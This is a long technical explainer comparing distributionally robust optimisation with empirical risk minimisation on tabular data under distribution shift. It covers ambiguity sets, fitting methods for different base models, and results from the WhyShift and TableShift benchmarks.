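# Distributionally robust optimisation, empirical risk minimisation and the choice of base model: what decides accuracy under distribution shift

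## What are empirical risk minimisation and distributionally robust optimisation, and what counts as a gain?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) trains a predictive model to do well on average over the data at hand. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains it to do well on the worst of a chosen set of data distributions, in case later data differ. When researchers have trained the same kind of model both ways and tested it on a new place or a later year, DRO has sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. On tabular data (one row per person or event), the kind of model and how its settings are tuned have usually mattered at least as much as the choice between ERM and DRO. DRO can help more on the subgroups where a model does worst, though with somewhat lower average performance.

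Distributionally robust optimisation came to machine learning from other fields. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to statistics, operations research and control theory, where people use it to make decisions under uncertainty when they don't know the probabilities.

In supervised learning, a computer fits a rule to examples whose answers are known, then applies the rule to new cases. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, which introduced the WhyShift testbed, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 2018 census records to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The model used nine features, including age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. The researchers trained it on 20,000 Californians and tested it in Puerto Rico. California is the source, the distribution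 that supplies the training data, and Puerto Rico is the target, the shifted distribution on which the model is tested. The model was right 81.4% of the time on Californians held back from training and 71.8% of the time in Puerto Rico.

### The two objectives

Training uses a loss, $\ell(f(x),y)$, to measure how bad a model $f$'s prediction is for a person with features $x$ and true outcome $y$. Accuracy is awkward to train on because it only counts right and wrong predictions, so a slight change to the model usually leaves it unchanged. The usual losses are smoother and grow as the model puts more probability on the wrong answer.

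ERM picks, from a class of models $\mathcal F$, the one with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

The formula gives every Californian equal weight, which is sensible if future cases come from the same distribution as the training data. It makes no allowance for future cases that come from a different one.

DRO replaces the average with a worst case. If $L_Q(f)$ stands for the expected loss of model $f$ on cases drawn from a distribution $Q$, the objective is:

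$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal P}\ L_Q(f),\qquad \mathcal P=\{Q:\ d(Q,\hat P_n)\le\epsilon\}$$

Here $\hat P_n$ is the training data treated as a distribution, with weight $1/n$ on each example, and $d$ is some measure of distance between distributions. The set $\mathcal P$ is the ambiguity set, and $\epsilon$ is its radius. For each model, DRO finds the distribution in the set that gives the largest expected loss, then chooses the model for which that largest loss is smallest. When the radius is zero, the set contains only $\hat P_n$, and DRO reduces to ERM. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction* (2023) describes a variant as a game in which an adversary may shift weight between training examples but incurs a penalty for each unit of departure from equal weights. This penalty limits the shift in place of the radius.

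An invented example shows how ERM and DRO can select different models. Suppose nine in ten training examples are of a common kind and one in ten of a rare kind. Model A has an average loss of 0.20 on the common kind and 1.20 on the rare kind; model B has 0.35 and 0.60. ERM selects A, whose overall average is 0.30 against 0.375 for B. If the ambiguity set contains every mixture in which the rare kind makes up at most 30% of cases, the worst-case loss is 0.50 for A and 0.425 for B, so DRO selects B. B has the lower loss on the target if the rare kind makes up more than a fifth of cases there, and A has the lower loss if it makes up less. The radius also matters, since with a limit of 15% DRO would have selected A too.

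Anyone who uses DRO must therefore choose a base model (the class $\mathcal F$), an ambiguity set and a radius. The ambiguity set determines what kind of change to guard against; some sets reweight the training examples, and others move them. ERM requires only a base model. The open-source software library described in *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines 14 formulations of DRO with 9 kinds of model to give 79 working methods.

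The base models fall into four classes. A linear model, such as logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. A support vector machine (SVM) separates the two outcomes with the boundary that has the widest margin, and a function called a kernel allows that boundary to curve. A tree ensemble combines many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether someone works more than 35 hours a week. A random forest averages trees grown independently, while gradient boosting (the method of XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier trees. A neural network passes the features through layers of adjustable weighted sums with simple non-linear functions in between, and the simplest kind is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Tabular foundation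 models are mostly neural networks too, but they are pretrained on many tables and predict for a new one from labelled examples given as context.

### How a target can differ from its source

An X-shift is a change in how often different inputs occur, while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Liu and colleagues created one using only data from California. People aged 25 or under made up 80% of the source data and 20% of the target data, and older people made up the rest. Accuracy fell by about 11 points. The link between features and income had hardly changed, but there were few older people in the source data to learn from.

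A Y|X-shift is a change in the relation itself. Two people with the same age, education, occupation and hours may have quite different chances of earning 50,000 dollars in California and in Puerto Rico. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, report a vivid example from an American online retailer that wanted to predict which new customers would never buy again. In the training data, customers who had received large discounts by email were more likely to leave. Then the firm launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, and among customers who joined afterwards the association ran the other way. The promotion also brought in a different mix of customers, so the retailer had an X-shift on its hands as well. (Duan and colleagues use the older names, covariate shift for X-shift and concept shift for Y|X-shift.)

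Since real shifts usually contain some of each, it helps to be able to divide the damage between them. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) offers a method. Let $P$ be the source and $Q$ the target. Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the expected loss of the same source-trained model on people with features $x$, in the source and in the target. And let $S$ be a shared distribution, concentrated on the inputs that are common in both places. The rise in loss then splits exactly:

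$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]-\mathbb E_P[\ell]=\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[R_P]-\mathbb E_P[R_P]}_{\text{X-shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{Y|X-shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{X-shift}}$$

The middle term holds the mix of people fixed and measures the effect of changing only how outcomes depend on their characteristics. The outer terms measure the effect of the change in the mix. Liu and colleagues applied this decomposition to California and Puerto Rico and attributed 89% of the fall in accuracy to the Y|X-shift.

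They suspected that language was the cause. Most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, and the divergence was strongest among college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education, where pay may depend on communication. The nine features didn't include language, so they added a column for English proficiency from the census survey, and the fall shrank from about ten points to about two. With South Dakota as the target, the same column made no significant difference.

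Whether a shift counts as a Y|X-shift therefore depends partly on which features the table records. Once the table includes proficiency in English, some of what looked like a change in the relation between features and outcome becomes a change in the mix of people. The distinction still matters in practice because the remedies differ. Reweighting the existing data can help with an X-shift, while a Y|X-shift may require adding a missing feature or collecting new data from the target.

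### Measuring the gain

Target accuracy is the share of correct predictions on target data. Write $A(m,b)$ for the target accuracy of base model $b$ trained by method $m$. Two differences, both in percentage points, then need to be kept apart:

$$\text{DRO gain for } b \;=\; A(\text{DRO},b)-A(\text{ERM},b)$$

$$\text{base-model effect of } b \text{ over } b' \;=\; A(\text{ERM},b)-A(\text{ERM},b')$$

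The DRO gain comes from changing the objective from ERM to DRO on the same base model, while the base-model effect comes from changing the base model and still training with ERM.

Neither number means much unless the methods being compared were tuned with similar effort. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training starts, such as the learning rate of a neural network. DRO adds at least one more, the radius, and each extra hyperparameter gives another chance of getting a good result by luck. In WhyShift, the grid for the MLP had 270 combinations of hyperparameter values, and the grid for one DRO method built on it had 1,890. To make the comparison fairer, Liu and colleagues tried at most 200 combinations for any method on any pair of source and target. Their grid for logistic regression had only 23 combinations, so comparisons between base models can still slightly favour those with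 larger grids.

The comparison also depends on which data the experimenter uses to choose among the settings. In source validation, the experimenter keeps the setting that does best on held-out source data. Oracle validation instead uses labelled target data, which would not be available if the target were truly unknown. Using oracle validation for one method and source validation for the other would give the first an advantage unrelated to its objective.

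Target accuracy also differs from the fall in accuracy between source and target. In the income case, logistic regression fell 7.3 points, from 80.5% in California to 73.2% in Puerto Rico, and XGBoost fell 9.7 points, from 81.4% to 71.7% (averages over repeated runs). The model with the smaller fall was also more accurate in Puerto Rico, but that need not happen, because a poor model can lose very little accuracy. A model that fits its source better may also be more accurate on the target even if its accuracy falls just as much. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), a comparison on another set of tabular tasks, concludes that improvements in source accuracy are likely to raise target accuracy too.

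Whether a method produces a gain also depends on whose accuracy is measured. Average target accuracy counts every person in the target equally. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, for instance one sex or one ethnic group. Worst-domain accuracy is the lowest accuracy across several targets. A model trained on California can be tested on fifty other places, and its accuracy on the worst of them may be far below the average. These measures can move in opposite directions. If a method gains five points on a group that makes up a tenth of the population and loses one point on everybody else, worst-group accuracy may rise by five points while average accuracy falls by 0.4.

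*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports both mean and worst accuracy for several models. For a shift from Massachusetts to Michigan, the tabular foundation model TabICL is slightly ahead of CatBoost on mean accuracy (79.73% against 79.60%) and slightly behind on worst accuracy (71.78% against 72.31%). These margins are too small to settle which model is better, but they show that a ranking can depend on which measure is used.

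The choice of measure matters for DRO because the method is meant to trade average performance for worst-case performance. In the experiments of *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), the robust models gave up some average performance for lower losses on difficult subpopulations. The same paper notes that when the actual shift is not the worst case, the DRO objective does not by itself guarantee better performance than ERM. Most of the theory does not address this case. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, observe that the established guarantees for DRO cover either performance on the source or the worst case over the ambiguity set, whereas Puerto Rico is one particular target and may be neither.

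Some studies report a metric other than accuracy. Duan and colleagues compare ERM with DRO on the same neural network, which is the right design for measuring a DRO gain, but they score both by AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. A one-point gain in AUROC is not equivalent to a one-point gain in accuracy, so the two shouldn't be averaged together.

Probably the most common mistake is to compare a robust neural network with an ordinary tree ensemble and attribute the difference to robustness. This is easy to do with WhyShift, because all its DRO methods run on MLPs (Liu and colleagues considered tree ensembles too difficult to adapt), while XGBoost is the usual standard for tabular data. In Puerto Rico, an MLP trained with chi-square DRO, which reweights the training examples within a limit, reached 73.2%, while XGBoost trained in the ordinary way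 reached 71.7%. The 1.5-point difference can't be attributed to robustness alone, because the base models also differ.

But the same MLP trained by ERM reached only 68.9%. The gain from DRO was therefore 4.3 points, and the base-model effect of using the MLP instead of XGBoost was minus 2.8. The 1.5-point difference is the sum of these two effects and doesn't measure either one. The 4.3-point gain is also uncertain, because over ten runs the MLP's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.5 points under ERM and 2.2 under DRO. Plain logistic regression trained by ERM also reached 73.2%, the same as the MLP trained by DRO.

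## What does each ambiguity set protect against, and how is it fitted to each kind of model?

The distance determines which distributions an ambiguity set contains. Some distances allow only the weights to change, so the distributions in the set contain the same Californians, with some weighted more heavily and others less. Other distances allow the Californians' data to change, so that someone who worked 40 hours a week now works 38. The distance also affects how hard a model is to fit, because a set that is easy to use with a neural network can be very hard to use with trees.

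### Reweighting the training examples

Write $\ell_i$ for the model's loss on training example $i$ and $q_i$ for the weight on that example. ERM fixes every weight at $1/n$. A reweighting method scores the model by its worst weighted average,

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,\ell_i\qquad\text{with}\quad q_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^n q_i=1,$$

and adds a limit on how far the weights may depart from $1/n$. CVaR-DRO, chi-square DRO and KL-DRO differ only in that limit.

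CVaR-DRO (from "conditional value at risk", a term used in finance) caps each weight separately:

$$q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

The worst case gives the highest-loss examples as much weight as the cap allows and the rest none, so it averages the loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss. The parameter $\alpha$ replaces the radius. At $\alpha=1$ every weight must equal $1/n$, and the method is ERM. As $\alpha$ falls, the set grows until one example can take all the weight. CVaR-DRO protects against a shift to a target that resembles any subpopulation making up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the source, without requiring anyone to specify that subpopulation in advance.

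Chi-square DRO limits the total squared departure from equal weights:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (nq_i-1)^2\le\epsilon.$$

While the radius is small enough that no weight reaches zero, the worst case has a simple form. If $\bar\ell$ is the average loss and $s$ the standard deviation of the losses, then

$$q_i=\frac1n\left(1+\sqrt\epsilon\,\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{s}\right),\qquad \text{worst-case loss}=\bar\ell+\sqrt\epsilon\,s.$$

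Chi-square DRO penalises uneven losses, and the penalty disappears as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. Conventions for the radius differ. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) puts a factor of one half in front of the sum, while the dro library leaves it out. A radius of 0.25 in the formula above is therefore 0.125 in the paper's notation, and copying a radius from a paper into a program may give a set of the wrong size.

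KL-DRO uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance from information theory:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\log(nq_i)\le\epsilon.$$

For a KL-divergence ball, the worst-case weight on example $i$ is proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, where $\ell_i$ is the example's loss and $\tau$ increases as the radius shrinks. All the weights are positive, and they approach $1/n$ as the radius goes to zero.

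Suppose a model has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2 on four training examples. The table gives the rounded worst-case weights and the model's score under each method.

| Method | Weight on 0.1 | Weight on 0.2 | Weight on 0.5 | Weight on 1.2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| CVaR-DRO, worst half | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Chi-square DRO, radius 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.715 |
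| KL-DRO, radius 0.125 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.725 |

The chi-square score is the average loss of 0.5 plus half the standard deviation of the four losses, which is 0.43, giving about 0.715. The KL radius is half the chi-square radius because, for small changes in the weights, the KL divergence is about half the chi-square distance. With the radii matched this way, the two methods give nearly the same result.

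CVaR-DRO behaves differently because it has a cap. Its weights in the table lie at a chi-square distance of exactly 1 from equal weights. If chi-square DRO had a radius of 1, it could put about 66% of the weight on the last example, and the score would rise to 0.93. CVaR-DRO over the worst half can't put more than 50% on any of the four. Either way the last example counts for far more than it does under ERM, which is unfortunate if its loss is high only because somebody recorded the wrong income. (DORO, a variant, ignores a fixed fraction of the highest-loss examples for this reason.)

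These sets cover X-shifts and Y|X-shifts together. Putting extra weight on older people changes the mix of inputs. Moving weight from higher-earning graduates to otherwise similar ones who earn less than 50,000 dollars changes the relation between input and outcome. But the weight can only go to people already in the sample. SkWDRO's *What is WDRO?*, the guide to a software library for Wasserstein DRO, points out that if the data come from a continuous distribution, that distribution lies outside every such set around the sample, since the sample consists of isolated points. The problem is milder for a census table, where many people share the same answers. Even so, a combination of age, occupation and hours that occurs in Puerto Rico but not in the Californian sample gets no weight at any radius.

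### Predefined groups and narrower sets

Group DRO also reweights, but by group. Someone first divides the training data into groups, and the method scores the model by its loss on the worst of them:

$$\max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. The ambiguity set consists of all mixtures of the groups. A mixture's loss is an average of group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and looking at the groups one by one is enough.

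If the losses of 0.1 and 1.2 belong to one group and those of 0.2 and 0.5 to another, the group averages are 0.65 and 0.35, and Group DRO scores the model at the higher average, 0.65. Because weights within a group stay equal, the example with a loss of 0.1 gets half the weight, which none of the methods in the table would give it. This equal weighting makes the method less sensitive to a single bad label, at least in a large group. But the method protects only against changes in the shares of predefined groups. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* includes a version in which the groups are the outcome classes, so the ambiguity set covers changes in how common each outcome is.

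Group DRO in this form has no radius to shrink, but it becomes ERM if there is only one group. Limiting how far the group shares may move from their training-data values adds a radius, and the method approaches ERM as the limit tightens. The earlier example, in which a rare kind of case could make up at most 30% of the mixture, had such a limit.

Other sets allow only one kind of shift. For X-shifts, the set of CVaR type contains every distribution of inputs $Q_0$ for which the source inputs are a mixture

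$$P_X=\alpha Q_0+(1-\alpha)Q_1$$

for some other distribution $Q_1$ and some $\alpha$ at or above a chosen minimum, while the relation of outcome to input stays as it is. For Y|X-shifts the same formula applies to $P_{Y|X}$, and the distribution of inputs stays fixed. To see the difference, suppose the model predicts a number, and the examples with losses of 0.1 and 1.2 have identical features, as do the two with losses of 0.2 and 0.5. With $\alpha$ at one half, the X-only set can favour the first pair but has to keep both of its outcomes, so the score is 0.65. The Y|X-only set has to keep both pairs but can pick the worse outcome in each, so the score is $(1.2+0.5)/2=0.85$.

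In principle, these sets suit someone who knows which kind of shift to expect. If an employment agency knows that its clients are getting older but sees no reason for the labour market to treat them differently, the joint sets guard against many shifts that it doesn't need to worry about.

### Moving the training examples

Wasserstein DRO allows the examples themselves to change. Its distance is the smallest average cost of turning one distribution into another by transporting probability from place to place:

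$$W(Q,\hat P_n)=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{\pi}\big[c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\big],\qquad \mathcal P=\{Q:\ W(Q,\hat P_n)\le\epsilon\}.$$

Here $\pi$ is a plan that matches the training data to $Q$, and $c$ is the cost of moving an example from $(x,y)$ to $(x',y')$. For classification, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, use the cost

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\|x-x'\|+\kappa\,\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\},$$

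so that $\kappa$ is the price of flipping a label. When the radius is zero nothing can move, and the method is again ERM.

The distributions in this set can include people who aren't in the sample, as long as they are close to people who are, so the set is well suited to guarding against measurement error or a slight drift in the features. The protection depends heavily on how distance between people is defined. Hours of work and years of age need a common scale, and it isn't obvious how far a nurse is from an electrician.

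In much of the theory, the radius is chosen to deal with sampling error. The set is made just large enough to contain the true source distribution, from which the training data are a random sample. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues cite a result that the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the source shrinks like $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ with $d$ features. With nine features, halving that distance would take about a thousand times as much data. They also cite work in which radii of order $n^{-1/2}$ are best in large samples, even though the resulting sets are too small to contain the source reliably. Under either rule the radius shrinks as the sample grows. But collecting more census data from California does not reduce the difference between California and Puerto Rico, so a radius meant to cover that shift has to be chosen another way.

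### When Wasserstein DRO is ordinary regularisation

Regularisation is the usual remedy for overfitting. It adds a penalty to the average loss based on the size of the model's weights, which keeps predictions from changing too much in response to small differences between examples. For linear models, Wasserstein DRO is often equivalent to regularisation.

Take a linear classifier with weight vector $w$, labels $y=\pm1$ and a loss $L(y\,w^\top x)$. Suppose the slope of $L$ never exceeds 1 in size, as is true of the log loss of logistic regression and the hinge loss of the SVM. Suppose too that inputs may move anywhere and that labels can't flip ($\kappa=\infty$). Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that Wasserstein DRO is then exactly

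$$\min_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(y_i\,w^\top x_i)+\epsilon\,\|w\|_*.$$

The radius is now the strength of the penalty. The norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that measures movement, so $\|w\|_*$ is the most that $w^\top x$ can change when $x$ moves by one unit. If Euclidean distance measures movement, the penalty is the Euclidean length of $w$. If the largest change in any one feature measures movement, the penalty is the sum of absolute weights, as in the lasso, a method that sets many weights to zero.

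Moving an example by a distance $\delta$ changes the model's output by at most $\delta\|w\|_*$, and the loss by no more than that because its slope is at most 1. The average move is at most $\epsilon$, so the average loss can rise by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_*$. Moving a tiny amount of weight very far, to where the loss is steepest, can bring the rise as close to this limit as we like. For the four losses above, if $\|w\|_*=2$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the worst case is $0.5+0.2=0.7$. Any other set of losses with an average of 0.5 would also give 0.7, so this method, unlike a reweighting method, puts no extra emphasis on the examples on which the model does badly.

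The worst-case distribution in this argument leaves almost all the data where they are and moves a vanishingly small fraction of one example's probability an enormous distance. No American state or territory looks like that, but the penalty is sensible for other reasons. If the inputs have a known range, such as a cap on weekly hours, the probability can't move as far and the simple formula no longer holds exactly, though a larger optimisation problem still gives the answer.

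The penalty in the formula is $\|w\|$, while the standard SVM penalises $\|w\|_2^2$. With a Euclidean cost, for every radius there is a strength of the squared penalty that gives the same solution, and vice versa. Tuning the penalty of an ordinary SVM therefore already searches through the models that Wasserstein DRO would produce. A well-regularised linear model trained by ERM thus has much of the effect of Wasserstein DRO, and a comparison with unregularised ERM would exaggerate the gain from DRO.

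The equivalence depends on labels that can't flip. Every distribution in the set then has the same share of each outcome as the training data. If a smaller share of people earn over 50,000 dollars in the target than in the source, the target lies outside the set at any radius. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues regard exact labels as an untenable assumption in most applications and recommend a finite $\kappa$. The problem then becomes

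$$\min_{w,\lambda,s}\ \lambda\epsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\quad\text{with}\quad s_i\ge L(y_iw^\top x_i),\quad s_i\ge L(-y_iw^\top x_i)-\kappa\lambda,\quad \lambda\ge\|w\|_*.$$

The second condition takes the loss under the flipped label, subtracts a penalty for flipping it, and compares the result with the loss under the recorded label. This comparison makes the problem more than plain norm regularisation, so Wasserstein DRO can produce a model here that a tuned norm penalty wouldn't.

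Hybrid sets combine several kinds of change. Sinkhorn DRO adds an entropy term to the transport cost, which spreads examples out instead of moving each one to a single worst-case point. Holistic robust DRO allows both small movements and KL reweighting. Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO also allows for a chosen fraction of corrupted data. Another variant sets separate penalties for moving an example and for changing its weight.

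### Fitting linear models and SVMs

All these objectives contain a maximum inside a minimum, which looks expensive, since each candidate model has its own worst case. For linear models a standard piece of mathematics, duality, replaces the inner maximum with a minimum over a few extra variables. For CVaR-DRO, Levy and colleagues give the identity

$$\max_q\ \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\ell_i=\min_{\eta}\ \left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n\max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)\right\}.$$

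The new variable $\eta$ is a threshold, and only losses above it count. In the four-loss example with $\alpha=0.5$, a threshold of 0.5 leaves an excess of 0.7 from the last example. Dividing by $\alpha n=2$ and adding back the threshold gives $0.35+0.5=0.85$, as before. A computer can now choose the model and the threshold together:

$$\min_{w,\eta,s}\ \eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\quad\text{with}\quad s_i\ge \ell_i(w)-\eta,\quad s_i\ge0.$$

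For a linear model with the hinge loss or log loss, each $\ell_i(w)$ is a convex function of the weights, so the whole problem is a convex program and any local minimum is a global one. Solving DRO "exactly" means finding this minimum to within a small numerical tolerance, which general-purpose solvers can do. Chi-square, KL and Wasserstein DRO each have their own convex programs.

A kernel SVM is linear in a transformed set of features, so nearly the same approach works. For Wasserstein DRO, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues let the examples move in the transformed space instead of the original one. This gives a conservative approximation to the original problem, which they can solve without writing out the transformed features.

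Exact solutions can be slow to compute, because a solver may need several constraints for each training example, and sometimes for each pair of examples. The X-only set needs them for pairs because few people share exactly the same features, so the method has to use information from neighbours. Its original form has a variable for every pair. Liu and colleagues found that a straightforward implementation took 41 seconds on 1,000 examples and over two hours on 10,000. Their dro library keeps only the links between nearest neighbours, which cuts the times to 0.14 and 2.7 seconds but makes the solution slightly approximate. They also cut the time for KL-DRO on 10,000 examples from 32 seconds to about 2 by passing all the constraints to the solver in one batch.

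### Fitting neural networks

The loss of a neural network is not a convex function of its weights, so a solver can't guarantee finding the best weights. The same is true in ERM, which therefore uses gradient descent. The computer draws a small random batch of examples, works out how the loss on each would change with each weight, averages these gradients, and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the average loss, then repeats the process with another batch.

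Reweighting DRO needs one extra step. After drawing a batch, the computer calculates the loss on each example and finds the worst-case weights $q_i$ within the batch. It then moves the network in the direction that reduces the weighted loss, using the gradient

$$\sum_{i\in\text{batch}} q_i\,\nabla\ell_i$$

in place of the plain average. If the batch consists of the four examples above and the method is chi-square DRO with a radius of 0.25, the last example supplies 45% of the weight instead of 25%. The step changes the losses, so the next batch needs new weights. Finding them takes little time compared with the gradients themselves. For CVaR-DRO it's only a matter of sorting the losses and averaging the gradients of the highest ones.

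Using batches introduces a bias, because a small batch may not contain the worst examples. Suppose we draw two of the four examples at a time and CVaR-DRO takes the worse one. The average score over the six possible pairs is 0.80, below the true 0.85. Levy and colleagues prove that for CVaR-DRO the bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, where $n$ is the batch size. A small $\alpha$ therefore needs larger batches. When $\alpha$ is 0.05, for example, a batch of 64 has only about three examples in its worst-off fraction. In their experiments, which trained linear models on images, the resulting error was negligible with batches of ten. The batch methods also needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than methods that use the whole training set at each step.

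Their guarantees cover convex losses, so the same procedure can train a neural network but isn't guaranteed to reach the best robust model. Another option is to use the dual formula and adjust its extra variables by gradient descent along with the network. This works tolerably for CVaR-DRO, but for chi-square DRO with a fixed radius it makes training unstable, and Levy and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found that it failed to converge in practice.

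Group DRO uses a similar loop but keeps one weight for each group and carries it over from batch to batch. For each batch, it raises the weights of groups with high average loss, rescales all the weights to add up to one, and takes a gradient step on the weighted sum of group losses. Carrying the weights over is useful because a batch may contain very few examples from a small group.

Wasserstein DRO has to search for worse inputs instead of worse weights. Its dual, as SkWDRO presents it, is

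$$\min_{f,\ \lambda\ge0}\ \lambda\epsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{z}\big\{\ell(f;z)-\lambda\,c(z_i,z)\big\},$$

where $z_i$ is a training example, $z$ is a candidate replacement for it, and $\lambda$ is the price of moving. A simple version of the loop keeps $\lambda$ fixed. For each example in the batch, the computer starts at the original input and takes a few small steps that raise the loss by more than the cost of the movement. It then updates the network to reduce the loss at the altered inputs. A handful of steps may stop well short of the worst input, and so the training can understate the worst case. If $\lambda$ is too low there may be no worst input at all, because the loss keeps rising faster than the cost.

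### Fitting tree ensembles

Before adding each tree, gradient boosting computes how the loss on each training example would change if the prediction moved up or down. It then fits the new tree to those gradients, which are large where the ensemble is most wrong. Libraries such as XGBoost and LightGBM let users supply their own loss, and the robust versions in the dro library rely on this.

In outline, each robust boosting round starts with the losses of the current ensemble and finds the worst-case weights, as for a neural network. It then multiplies each example's gradient by its weight, fits a new tree to the weighted gradients, and adds a scaled-down copy of that tree to the ensemble.

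Ordinary boosting already concentrates on the examples with high losses, and reweighting strengthens this tendency. With the log loss, the gradient for the example with a loss of 1.2 is about 7 times as large as for the one with a loss of 0.1. The chi-square weights from the table raise this ratio to about 25. The procedure is approximate because it builds each tree greedily, one split at a time, and never revises the earlier trees, which it grew for different weights.

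Random forests fit this scheme less easily because their trees are trained independently, so there is no running loss from which to calculate new weights. Wasserstein DRO is difficult to apply to any tree ensemble. A tree's prediction stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, then jumps, so the gradient at the original input is usually zero and can't guide the search for a worse one.

### Which combinations exist

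The dro library has 14 formulations and nine categories of base model, and supports 79 of the 126 possible combinations. Seven of the categories are two kinds of linear regression, the linear SVM, logistic regression, kernel methods, tree ensembles and neural networks. The other two are for users' own losses or models, one with exact fitting and one with approximate fitting. The table shows how Liu and colleagues fit the main ambiguity sets.

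| Ambiguity set | Linear models and SVMs | Tree ensembles | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | exact | approximate | approximate |
| Chi-square | exact | approximate | approximate |
| KL divergence | exact | approximate | not included |
| Wasserstein | exact | not included | approximate |
| CVaR for X-shifts only or Y\|X-shifts only | exact | not included | not included |
| Predefined groups (added after the 2025 paper) | exact | not included | approximate |

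Some of the combinations missing from the table are possible. KL-DRO can be fitted to a neural network with the same loop as chi-square DRO and a different formula for the weights. Wasserstein DRO on trees is missing because it is hard to fit. In the current release, Liu and colleagues list robust trees only for CVaR, chi-square and KL, all using XGBoost or LightGBM.

Before this library, someone who wanted to test DRO on tabular data almost had to use a neural network, because making one robust takes only a few extra lines in an existing training loop. Robust boosting requires a special loss for each ambiguity set, and robust linear models require a separate convex program for each. Some of those programs were also too slow for a large benchmark. If a method takes two hours to fit, trying 200 settings on a single source-target pair would take 400 hours. In the first version of WhyShift,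 Liu and colleagues compared 22 algorithms across more than 86,000 configurations.

Convention probably mattered as well, since CVaR-DRO and chi-square DRO on a linear model are not especially hard to program. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* uses MLPs for every form of DRO because, it says, this is standard in earlier comparisons and the original DRO and Group DRO papers did the same. TableShift and WhyShift both included boosted trees, and WhyShift also combined XGBoost with methods for imbalanced data and for fairness. But neither trained trees with DRO, so neither could measure how DRO would affect XGBoost.

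## How much does DRO change accuracy on new states, cities and years?

In WhyShift, Liu and colleagues compared ERM directly with five forms of DRO by training an MLP with each method and testing them all on the same shifted data. Across the 22 settings in their appendix, every form of DRO was less accurate than ERM on average, by 0.4 to 2.0 points. The difference varied widely between shifts, and in the seven they highlight, chi-square DRO ranged from 4.3 points more accurate than ERM to 6.3 points less accurate.

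### How the experiment worked

Three of the five datasets come from the American census survey that supplied the income example. Their tasks are to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, whether someone aged 18 to 35 lives at the same address as a year earlier, and whether a low-income person under 65 has public health insurance. The other two concern traffic, and their tasks are to predict whether a road accident causes a long delay and whether a taxi ride lasts more than half an hour.

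Each setting has one source and one or more targets. A model trained on one state's census records is tested on 50 other states and territories, an accident model on 13 other states, and a taxi model on three other cities. Two settings train on insurance data from 2010 and test on three later years, and two more are versions of the young-to-old shift within California. Together, the settings give 666 source-target pairs. For the main results, Liu and colleagues picked seven settings and one target in each to cover a wide range of Y|X-shifts. Because these seven are not a random sample of shifts, averaging the results over them does not estimate the result for a new state or city.

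The 22 methods were three simple learners (logistic regression, an SVM and the MLP), three tree ensembles, five forms of DRO, six methods for imbalanced data and five for fairness. The five forms of DRO were chi-square DRO, CVaR-DRO, a DORO version of each, and Group DRO. All five used an MLP, so the right baseline for them is the MLP trained by ERM. In the census data, the groups for Group DRO were men and women. Liu and colleagues left Group DRO out of the traffic tasks because they couldn't easily define a small number of groups there.

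They drew 20,000 examples from the source for training, another 20,000 from the source for validation and 20,000 from the target for testing. For the traffic data, each of these sets had 8,000 examples. When a source was too small, they trained on 80% of it and validated on the rest, which left about 4,250 training examples from Mississippi and 5,070 from Nebraska.

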